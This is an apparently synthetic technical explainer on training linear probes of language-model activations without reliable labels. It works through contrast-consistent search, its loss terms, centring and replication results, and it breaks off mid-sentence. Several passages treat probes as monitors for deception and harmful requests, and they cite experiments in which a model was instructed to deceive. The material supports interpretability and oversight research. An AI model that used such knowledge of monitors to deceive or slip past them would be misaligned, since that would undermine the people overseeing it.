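# Loss functions for training probes of model internals from weak or contrastive labels

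## What a probe is and where its labels come from

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal numbers as input and estimates whether a concept is present, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a statement is true. Researchers train the probe separately, without changing the network. Probes are attractive for monitoring because the network already produces these numbers, so running a probe takes little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyber-attacks. This work informed the probes Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

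A probe normally learns from correctly labeled examples. For truth, deception and other concepts that people especially want to detect, labels can be scarce or wrong, so the training objective has to compensate.

### From activations to a probability

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of numbers, often thousands long. Building a probe requires choosing a layer and a token position. Kramár and colleagues use a layer from the middle of the model, and their simplest probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses the last token in the last layer by default.

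A linear probe holds one weight for each entry of the activation x, plus a constant b called the bias, and computes the score

z = w·x + b.

With x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, 2) and b = −0.5, the score is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 2. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the score to a number p between 0 and 1 that one can treat as a probability. Here, p = σ(2) ≈ 0.88. The score is called the logit and equals the logarithm of the odds, so ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2. A threshold, such as 0.5, turns the probability into a decision.

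The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along it an activation lies. A classifier this simple may work if concepts correspond to directions, or small sets of directions, inside the network. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) cites a line of intervention experiments as empirical support for it.

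### How training sets the weights

Training a probe requires a loss, a formula whose value is large when the probe does badly and small when it does well. The usual choice for labelled examples is cross-entropy, which equals −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when the label is 0, where p is the probe's output. If the probe outputs 0.88, the loss is 0.13 when the label is 1 and 2.12 when the label is 0.

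Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, each moving the weights opposite to the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Under cross-entropy, a step on one example with label y and step size η adds −η(p − y)x to the weights and −η(p − y) to the bias. If the activation above has the label 0 and η is 0.1, one step moves w to about (0.82, 0.59, 1.96) and b to −0.59, which lowers the output for that example from 0.88 to 0.81. Kramár and colleagues make 1,000 such updates, each computed on the whole training set with a refined version of the rule. Training a linear probe with cross-entropy is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

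The concept enters this calculation only through the labels y. Running the same procedure with a different column of zeros and ones returns a different direction, with no warning that the labels have changed.

One can also find a direction without labels by taking the top principal component of a set of points, which is the direction along which they vary most. For the four points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), it is the horizontal axis, which accounts for 90% of the variance. The direction of greatest variance may be unrelated to the concept.

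### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly at a given threshold. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, a probe with a threshold of 0.5 classifies two of the four correctly, so its accuracy is 50%. The positive scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and a value near 0 means that the probe separates the classes well but scores negatives above positives.

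Accuracy is misleading when one class is much more common than the others. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe that predicted named-entity labels (person, place and so on) with 93.5% accuracy, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1%.

### Four labelling situations

The easiest case is when the labels can be trusted. Elazar and colleagues trained their probes on 100,000 words from standard collections of English text, each labeled with its part of speech. Even trusted labels can fit more than one direction. When an activation has more entries than there are training examples, many directions usually fit every label. If all the true statements in a training set also happen to be short, a direction for length fits as well as one for truth. The loss and any penalties on the weights then determine which direction the probe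 learns.

With noisy weak labels, every example has a label, but nobody knows which labels are wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) produced such labels on purpose by training a small model on correct answers and using it to label new examples for a much larger one. The damage from wrong labels depends on the pattern of errors. If a labeller flips 20% of answers at random, the best-fitting probability for a true statement is 0.8, which is still above one half, so the statement is still classified as true. But if a labeller always misreads double negatives, the probe will learn to mislabel them too, provided it can detect them from the activations. The weak labels in the paper had errors that depended on the input in this way, which it describes as much harder to address than uniform noise. Plain cross-entropy treats every label as correct, so a loss for weak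 labels needs an assumption about when to overrule one.

To make oriented pairs, a builder changes one thing in a known direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) has a model judge factual statements under an instruction to be truthful, neutral or deceptive. If the truthful and deceptive versions of one statement are paired, the topic stays fixed and the order is certain. But every other difference between the two prompts, including the wording of the instruction, also has the same order in every pair. The order is also certain only for what the builder changed. Under the deceptive instruction, the model in the study, Gemma-2-9B, still gave the factually correct answer 40% of the time, so a pair can be labelled correctly for "told to deceive" but wrongly for "deceives". Because the pairs do not determine which of these differences the probe should follow, the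 loss ends up determining it.

In the last situation, the order of each pair is unknown. Burns and colleagues (2022) take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one version is true, but the training data don't record which. Most of their training sets have 600 questions, so there are 2^600 ways to mark one version of each as true. If the activations have at least 600 entries, a linear probe can in general reproduce any of these markings, so the pairs alone rule out almost none of them. The loss therefore has to provide the basis for preferring one marking over another.

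The pairs cannot easily supply the sign of the direction. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves their structure unchanged, so something outside the pairs must determine which end of the direction means true. In their evaluations, the 2022 team report the better of the two readings. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) pick the sign with the higher AUROC in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Both methods require correct answers, which are available in an experiment but not for questions that nobody can answer.

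### Why reliable labels may be missing

Sometimes people cannot tell whether an answer is correct. Burns and colleagues (2023) imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code is safe to run or does what the user asked. At other times people judge confidently and are wrong. Human-written text contains common misconceptions, and a model trained to imitate it may repeat them. Training on human ratings has a related weakness, since raters reward errors they fail to notice. Canavan and colleagues cite work in which training on human feedback made models more convincing without making them more accurate.

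Confident errors are probably worse for probe training than reviewers' inability to judge. Reviewers who cannot judge tend to leave gaps or guess, and disagreement between them makes the problem detectable. But reviewers who share a misconception agree with one another, so their labels pass ordinary quality checks.

One way around the shortage is to train a probe on easy examples, which people can label reliably, and hope that it also works on hard ones. Canavan and colleagues train on labelled comparisons of which number is larger, then test on school mathematics problems and other tasks. They also test methods that use no labels. No method of either kind performed reliably on datasets built to resemble harder real conditions.

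Nearly all such experiments simulate the shortage of labels. The researchers choose questions with known answers, withhold the answers during training and use them only for scoring. They can also use the answers to train an ordinary supervised probe, whose accuracy serves as a ceiling for comparison. In the 2022 experiments of Burns and colleagues, the supervised probe averaged 83.7% accuracy across five models, so most of the answers could be recovered from the models' activations. When the labels really are unavailable, nobody can compute this ceiling, and a probe may fail because the network does not represent the answer at all.

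### How the field got here

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016, Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes to the layers of image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers. These studies all used ordinary labels. In 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains truth probes on pairs of statements with no label for which one is true. In 2023, OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments turned attention to labels from a weaker source, though they retrained whole models rather than fitting probes.

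### What a probe shows

A probe that does well on fresh examples shows that the layer contains the information in a linearly readable form. No layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it, yet Alain and Bengio found that their probes' error in ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at a late layer. The network had rearranged information already in the input into a form that a weighted sum can use.

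A probe's accuracy may partly reflect its own ability to learn the task, rather than information in the model's activations. To check for this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses a control task, which gives each word a random label so that a probe can succeed only by memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones has a selectivity of 30 points. Linear probes tend to be more selective than non-linear ones. Belinkov adds that it is less clear how to build such a control for properties of whole sentences, and truth is one of these properties.

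High probe accuracy does not show that the network uses the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every sentence was in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. A small non-linear probe still recovered tense from one of the encoders with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training data had mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the same type of encoder started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy was about 61%.

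Removing the information gives a more direct test. Elazar and colleagues found the directions in the language model BERT that predict a property and deleted them until no linear probe could beat guessing. Probes had identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet deleting that property left BERT's word-prediction accuracy almost unchanged (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Deleting fine-grained parts of speech cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%, while deleting an equal number of random directions cut it to 56%. Probes could read both properties, but of the two, only part of speech mattered to BERT's word predictions. The deletion took place at the end of the network, though, so earlier layers may well have used phrase boundaries.

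Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran a similar test on small transformers that learn to close nested brackets. On the harder versions of the task, deleting the readable signal for nesting depth did not reduce accuracy, whereas blocking attention to the matching bracket destroyed performance. Further interventions suggested that the attention mechanism does use the depth signal in some way, so even these results don't show that the signal is unused.

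Truth probes have the same problem in a milder form. Tiwari and colleagues split the activations of Gemma-2-9B into 16,384 candidate features and ranked them twice, once by alignment with a truth probe and once by how strongly the model's True or False answer responds to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Deleting features on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. The probe therefore reads some information that drives the answer and a good deal that apparently does not. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in vision models that count objects, where some middle-layer activations influence the answer although probes can barely read the count from them.

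How much this matters depends on what the probe is used for. A monitor can be useful even if it reads information that the network does not use, as long as that information continues to accompany the behaviour of interest, which the training data does not guarantee.

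## The contrast-consistent search loss, step by step

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses no labels, so Burns and colleagues rely instead on the fact that a clear-cut question cannot have both "Yes" and "No" as its answer. CCS searches for a probe whose outputs satisfy this constraint on every training pair.

### The procedure

1. Write each question twice, once with each possible answer. The answers need not be "Yes" and "No". For film reviews they are "Positive" and "Negative".
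2. Run the model on both versions and store the activation at the last token.
3. Average the activations of all the "Yes" versions and subtract this mean from each of them. Do the same separately for the "No" versions. Call the resulting activations of one pair x+ and x−.
4. Start a linear probe with random weights and lower the CCS loss by gradient descent for 1,000 passes over the training pairs.
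5. Repeat step 4 from ten random starts and keep the probe with the lowest loss. This choice requires no labels.
6. To answer a question, average p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), and answer "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

Step 6 averages p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) because both estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes", and training pushes them towards agreement but doesn't guarantee that they are equal. If the probe outputs 0.9 for the "Yes" version and 0.2 for the "No" version, the two estimates are 0.9 and 0.8, and their average is 0.85.

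The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x+) is larger than p(x−). For a linear probe, this happens exactly when w·(x+ − x−) is positive, so the bias b cancels and the answer depends only on the difference between the two activations. CRC-TPC, a simpler method from the same paper, uses the top principal component of these differences as the probe direction.

### What centring removes and what it assumes

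The two versions of a question end in different words, and this difference strongly affects the activations. Without step 3, a probe could achieve a low loss by detecting only the last word. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second is 1 for a true version and −1 for a false one. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 outputs 0.993 for every "Yes" version and 0.007 for every "No" version. These outputs are confident and add up to one, so the loss is almost zero even though the probe classifies every "Yes" version as true, whether or not it is.

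In an example with four questions, the correct answer is "Yes" for two and "No" for the other two. The "Yes" versions have the activations (5, 1), (5, 1), (5, −1) and (5, −1), and their mean is (5, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) twice and (0, −1) twice. The "No" versions end up at the same two points. The subtraction therefore removes the effect of the appended word but keeps the difference between true and false statements.

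Centring also forces the scores w·x to average zero within each group, whatever the weights are, so no probe can place all the "Yes" versions on the same side of zero. The method therefore assumes balanced classes, which is harmless when half of the correct answers are "Yes". If all four correct answers were "Yes", every "Yes" version would be (5, 1), the mean would also be (5, 1), and centring would leave only zeros. With nine "Yes" answers in ten, the truth entry of the "Yes" versions would be 0.2 for the nine and −1.8 for the tenth. The signs are still correct, but the nine are so close to zero that a little noise can flip them.

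Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in all their datasets, which requires having the labels. Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of imbalance by varying the share of correct solutions in a training set of school mathematics problems. When every solution was correct, CCS did significantly worse than with a balanced set, as the calculation above predicts. When every solution was incorrect, it did about as well as with a balanced set or better. They call this surprising, since centring should remove truth in that case too. Real activations presumably carry some information about truth that varies from question to question, and subtracting a mean does not remove it. It is therefore hard to predict how much an imbalanced dataset will harm CCS.

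Centring needs a group of inputs. When Burns and colleagues moved a probe to a new dataset, they centred the new activations with that dataset's own means. A monitor that receives one input at a time would have to use stored means, which may not suit the new inputs.

### The two terms of the loss

For one pair, the consistency term is

(p(x+) + p(x−) − 1)²

and the confidence term is

min(p(x+), p(x−))².

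The loss for the pair is their sum, and the training loss is the average over all pairs. The table works through some cases, and its last column uses a corrected confidence term, explained below. A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so the rows with those values are limits.

| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Loss with symmetric confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
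| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The pair (0.5, 0.5) shows why consistency is not enough. Its probabilities add up to one, so the consistency term is zero, but they don't favor either answer. The confidence term adds 0.25 to the loss. At (0, 0), the confidence term is zero even though both answers have zero probability, and the consistency term adds 1.

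A probe can also ignore its input and output the same number p every time. Its loss is then (2p − 1)² + p² = 5p² − 4p + 1, which is smallest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. A probe with a loss above 0.2 therefore does worse by this measure than one that always outputs 0.4.

It is odd that the best constant is 0.4 and not 0.5. The reason is that the original confidence term is small only when one of the outputs is near 0. An output near 1 does not lower it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, replace it with a symmetric version,

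min(p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+), 1 − p(x−))²,

which is small when either output is near either extreme. The best constants are then 0.4 and 0.6, each with a loss of 0.2, so the downward bias is gone. The rows (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8) show the same correction. Each is the mirror image of the other, with every probability p replaced by 1 − p. The original loss is 0.05 for one and 0.02 for the other, while the symmetric loss is 0.02 for both. When the two outputs add up to exactly one, the original and symmetric terms are equal, so the correction matters only for inconsistent pairs.

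### Why the starting point matters

Suppose a pair of outputs starts at (0.51, 0.49), close to where a weak random probe might put it. The consistency term is zero. The confidence term depends only on the lower output, so the first step of gradient descent pushes 0.49 down. The sum then falls below one, and the consistency term pushes the other output up. The pair moves towards (1, 0), whereas a pair that started at (0.49, 0.51) would move towards (0, 1). All the pairs share one set of weights, so they cannot move independently, but the starting weights still influence which answers the probe ends up classifying as true.

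Unlike cross-entropy for a linear probe, the CCS loss is not convex. Different starting points can therefore lead to different results, which is why the procedure includes restarts. If a probe has a symmetric loss below 0.25, reversing the sign of its weights and bias changes every output p to 1 − p and leaves the loss unchanged. The probe halfway between these two has zero weights and bias, so it outputs 0.5 for everything and has a loss of 0.25. This is higher than the loss at both ends, which is impossible for a convex function.

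### Telling "true" from "false"

The sign reversal in that argument also explains why CCS cannot determine which of its two answers means "true". The reversed probe gives the opposite answer to every question but has the same symmetric loss. Under the original loss, the two probes' losses can differ slightly on inconsistent pairs, but the difference depends on whether the outputs add up to more or less than one, which is unrelated to truth.

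Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose the sign, but an appendix to their paper describes a way to choose it without labels if the model can evaluate compound sentences. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one cluster and "Cats are reptiles" in the other. If the clusters correspond to truth and falsehood, exactly one of the statements is true, so joining them with "and" gives a false sentence and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The cluster that contains the "and" sentence is therefore the false cluster. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) applied this idea in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, using conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

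The remedy depends on the probe working on compound sentences, and some evidence suggests it may not. *CCS on compound sentences*, which covers about 500 evaluations, found that probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to keep their performance on compound ones in Llama 2 70B, though there was some transfer in Llama 3 70B. The probe need not be right about every compound sentence, since choosing a sign takes only one bit of information, which a majority vote over many sentences can provide. But a vote does not help if the errors all go the same way, for example because the word "and" itself moves the activation towards one cluster.

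*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a maintained software package for these methods, handles the sign with Platt scaling, which fits a multiplier and an offset to the probe's score. A negative multiplier reverses the probe's answers. Platt scaling ordinarily uses labelled examples, so it is convenient for research but does not solve the problem when no labels exist.

### The 2022 results

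Burns and colleagues ran the original experiments on six language models, all from 2021 or earlier, and ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, identifying the topic of a text, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about a passage. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them, and tested on the rest. They worded each task in about nine ways and averaged the results.

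They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which asks the model the question and takes the answer the model gives the higher probability. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so they also calibrated this baseline by shifting the threshold until each answer was chosen half the time. Like centring, calibration assumes balanced classes. They used a supervised linear probe (logistic regression) as the ceiling.

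| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Logistic regression with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The means exclude the sixth model, T0, because it was trained on nine of the ten datasets. More than half of CCS's four-point advantage comes from T5. Over the other four models, the advantage averages a little under two points. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the calibrated baseline.

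Probes trained on one dataset usually worked on others, even with different answer words. Training on Amazon reviews alone gave an average accuracy of 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than training on each dataset separately. In another test, the team used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words, and put the answer word in the middle of the prompt so that the model's output at the last token should carry little information about it. CCS classified Amazon reviews with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a zero-shot method adapted to this setting. CCS therefore seems to do more than recover what the model would have answered.

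### The misleading prefix

Burns and colleagues hoped that CCS would still work when a model's output was false. To test this, they put absurdly wrong answers before each question, including a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then give more wrong answers, even if its activations still encode the correct ones.

Most of the models were hardly affected. But for UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

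This is weaker evidence about lying than it first appears, because a prefix with correct answers had a qualitatively similar effect. The drop may therefore have come from the unusual format rather than from imitation of falsehoods. The result also depended on whether the activations came from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input, or its decoder, which produces the answer. The figures above are for the encoder. With decoder activations, the misleading prefix lowered CCS accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, a drop similar to that of the zero-shot baseline. The paper includes no test on a model that deceives deliberately.

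### Roger's replication

The most detailed early check is Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023). He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, kept only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, and ran everything with ten random seeds. He warned that the original code contained major bugs and used a modified version.

A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets together was about as accurate as separate probes for each, which supports part of the original claim. The single probe therefore detects something the datasets share.

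But random directions also did surprisingly well. Roger tested probes at their random starting weights and found an average accuracy of 75% on some of the easy datasets. Part of this comes from using the test labels to choose the better sign, which turns a probe that is wrong 75% of the time into one that is right 75% of the time. On 400 independent coin flips, the same choice would raise the expected accuracy only from 50% to about 52%, so most of the effect must come from the activations of true and false versions lying far enough apart that many directions partly separate them. In a reply below the post, Burns agreed that random probes are a better baseline than 50%, but doubted that they do so well for most models and datasets. He also pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate to a fifth.

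Roger then tested whether the CCS direction is unique by training 20 probes in sequence, requiring each one's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy declined only slightly. On UnifiedQA, with all datasets combined, it fell from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second. He concluded that there are many truth-like directions and that finding the one that represents the model's beliefs might be hard.

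In Burns's reading, twenty perpendicular probes need not correspond to twenty different concepts, and a small example supports him. If all true statements are at (1, 1) and all false ones are at (−1, −1), the horizontal and vertical axes each separate the statements perfectly and give identical answers, even though they are perpendicular. Roger's data are consistent with this reading. When he removed the single direction running from the average false activation to the average true one, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. The result with twenty probes does still show that deleting the CCS direction is a poor way to remove truth from a model, because most of the information survives.

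His findings on the loss itself are less favourable. On test data, the CCS loss was sometimes higher than 0.2, which a constant output of 0.4 achieves. The probes had overfitted, which is unsurprising with a few hundred pairs and activations of 1,024 or 4,096 entries. They often rated both answers to a new question as true, or both as false, with high confidence. Accuracy can still be high in such cases. If a probe outputs 0.99 for a correct "Yes" and 0.90 for "No", the loss is 0.79 + 0.81 = 1.60, but the probe still picks the right answer because "Yes" has the higher output. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the outputs behave like probabilities. Burns replied that he cared mainly about accuracy, and that one could always include the questions of interest in the unlabelled training set.

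GPT-J gave unstable results for another reason. When Roger added a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer, CCS on the last layer became much less accurate, but supervised probes did not. Reading the activations eight layers earlier made CCS more robust. He suggests that the last layer of such a model mostly holds information for predicting the next word, and that after a suffix this information may have little to do with truth.

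### Results from different random starts

Roger found that, on datasets where CCS was accurate, different seeds led to roughly similar directions. Schouten and Bloem (2025) examined the effect of the starting point on a wider range of data in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. They trained CCS probes with the symmetric loss on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, using 30 random starts for each of nine datasets. They read the activation either at the answer word or at the full stop after it. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over the starts.

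| Dataset | Answer word (%) | Full stop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 91 ± 0 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 |
| Cities and their countries | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 93 ± 0 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?) | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |
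| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

The starting point hardly matters on simple factual statements and reviews, but on the harder datasets it can decide whether the probe works at all. In the paper's comparison of CCS with other methods, the 30 probes for SNLI at the answer word ranged from 49% to 90%, with a median of 86%, so someone who trained only one probe might report either a success or a failure. Schouten and Bloem attribute the spread to pairs that differ in several features at once, so that different starting points lead to different features.

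Keeping the run with the lowest loss, as in the original procedure, reduces the spread but may not select the most accurate probe. Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 seeds to show how robust the methods were. In some of their experiments, the accuracies formed two groups because some seeds led to the intended feature and others to a distracting one. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss, so the loss alone gives no reason to prefer the group that tracks truth.

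CCS has scored lower on later benchmarks than on the original ten datasets. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used the original training settings and obtained accuracies of 67% on GSM8K (school mathematics), 63% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 53% on Alpaca (instructions and responses). These figures are for the best layer and the better of the two signs, and accuracy varied considerably from layer to layer.

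## Why rewarding confidence helps

Burns and colleagues added the confidence term to rule out a probe that outputs 0.5 for every input. Schouten and Bloem found that other ways of ruling out this probe work much worse, which suggests that the term also helps in another way. On their data, the confidence term is mostly responsible for finding an accurate direction, although nothing in its formula involves truth or negation.

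### Training with one term missing

Schouten and Bloem trained probes on the activations at the answer word, using the five datasets on which CCS had worked reliably. They trained some probes with both loss terms, some with only the symmetric confidence term, and some with only the consistency term. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over random starts.

| Dataset | Both terms (%) | Confidence only (%) | Consistency only (%) | Consistency only, with 0.5 blocked (%) |
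|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 66 ± 11 | 59 ± 7 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 | 64 ± 13 | 74 ± 14 |
| Cities and their countries | 99 ± 0 | 98 ± 4 | 70 ± 14 | 67 ± 12 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 67 ± 9 | 64 ± 9 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 | 58 ± 7 |

Confidence alone comes within three points of the full loss on four of the five datasets. Consistency alone never gets above 70%.

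The last column shows a test of the stated reason for the confidence term. A linear probe without a bias outputs 0.5 for every training example if its weight vector is zero or perpendicular to every training activation. The second case is possible when the activations have more entries than there are examples. Schouten and Bloem prevented the first case by fixing the length of the weight vector at one, and the second by discarding every direction in which the training activations have no component. Either fix alone left accuracy between 61% and 77%, and the two together gave the figures in the table. Adding both fixes to the full loss changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

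The consistency term is zero whenever w is perpendicular to the pair sum x+ + x−, because two outputs add up to one exactly when their logits are equal and opposite. With 600 pairs of activations that have 4,096 entries each, the 1,200 activations span about 1,200 dimensions, and the 600 sums span at most 600 of these. That leaves about 600 independent directions that satisfy every training pair without outputting 0.5 for every activation. Truth may lie along one of them, but the consistency term is zero for all of them.

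### A pull towards high-variance directions

To see what the confidence term adds, Schouten and Bloem measured how much of each probe's weight vector lies in the space spanned by the first few principal components of the activations. On IMDb reviews, this share was almost zero for probes trained only for consistency, and adding the confidence term increased it. Probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first component (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular). Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 in absolute value.

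High variance has no necessary connection with truth. The pull toward it improves accuracy partly because researchers build pairs whose two members differ very little, so the intended difference is often among the strongest components, especially at the answer word.

Rewarding confidence also helps because the consistency term measures the wrong quantity. Suppose a pair has logits of 0.01 and 0.01 along direction A, and 2 and −1.8 along direction B. The consistency term is about 0.00003 for A and 0.0005 for B, so A's loss is about twenty times lower, even though A gives both members the same score and B gives them nearly opposite ones. A's loss is low only because its logits are so small that both outputs are close to 0.5. Schouten and Bloem conclude that a probe should have high relative contrast consistency, which means that the pair sums vary little along its direction compared with the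 activations themselves. The confidence term achieves this indirectly, by steering the probe away from directions such as A. It does so even when the intended feature is not among the salient ones, so they call it an imperfect solution and replace the two terms with an eigenvalue problem.

### The two terms at the start of training

One can derive the pull from the loss. A probe that starts with small weights has logits close to zero, where the sigmoid is almost a straight line: σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4. Let z+ and z− be the two logits of a pair and m the larger of their absolute values. The more extreme of the two outputs is then m/4 away from one half, so

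symmetric confidence term ≈ (1/2 − m/4)² ≈ 1/4 − m/4

consistency term ≈ (z+ + z−)²/16.

When the logits are small, confidence lowers the loss linearly and inconsistency raises it quadratically, so confidence dominates. This holds even in the worst case, when both members of a pair have the same logit. If both logits are 0.02, confidence lowers the loss by 0.005 and inconsistency raises it by only 0.0001. At 0.2 the figures are 0.047 and 0.010. At 1 they are 0.18 and 0.21, so inconsistency outweighs confidence. For a pair with equal logits, the loss is lowest when both outputs are 0.6 or both are 0.4, the best constant outputs from the previous section.

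Early training therefore favours whatever makes m large on average. For a weight vector of a given length, m is larger when the vector points along a direction in which the activations are widely spread. If the activations lie at ±3 along one direction and at ±1 along another, the same weight makes m three times as large along the first.

A small example shows how the confidence and consistency terms interact. Let the first entry of each activation be 3 or −3 depending on the topic of the question, which both members of a pair share. Let the second entry be 1 for a true version and −1 for a false one. With positive weights w = (c, d), the logits of a pair are 3c + d and 3c − d on the first topic, and −3c + d and −3c − d on the other. In both cases m = 3c + d, so the confidence term at first raises the topic weight c three times as fast as the truth weight d. The pair sum is 6c or −6c, which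 makes the consistency term about 2.25c². This penalty grows with c but does not depend on d, so it soon stops the growth of c while d continues to rise.

Without the consistency term, c and d would keep growing in a three-to-one ratio, and the probe would point mostly at topic. Its answers would still be correct, because they depend only on w·(x+ − x−), which is 2d or −2d once the shared topic cancels. This probably explains much of why confidence alone succeeded in the ablation, since the final subtraction removes much of what the consistency term would have removed during training. In real activations the cancellation is imperfect and the differences within pairs are noisy, so a probe that puts most of its weight on shared features may lose accuracy, as on IMDb.

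### Why confidence alone does not collapse

Burns and colleagues wrote that the confidence term by itself "also has a degenerate solution". This seems to conflict with the ablation, but the solution depends on their probe having a bias. With zero weights and a large negative bias, the probe outputs almost 0 for every input, and only the consistency term penalizes this.

Schouten and Bloem's probe has no bias, so centring keeps its average logit at zero. Pushing some outputs towards 0 therefore forces others towards 1, and the probe cannot give every training example the same confident answer. Training with a confidence term alone requires this or some other constraint on the balance of the outputs.

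### Entropy minimisation

Rewards for confidence are much older than CCS. *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) studied classifiers that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. An unlabelled example does not affect the likelihood that an ordinary classifier maximises, so it can help only if one assumes that where examples lie is related to their class. Grandvalet and Bengio assume that the classes overlap little.

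They express this through entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an output p it is

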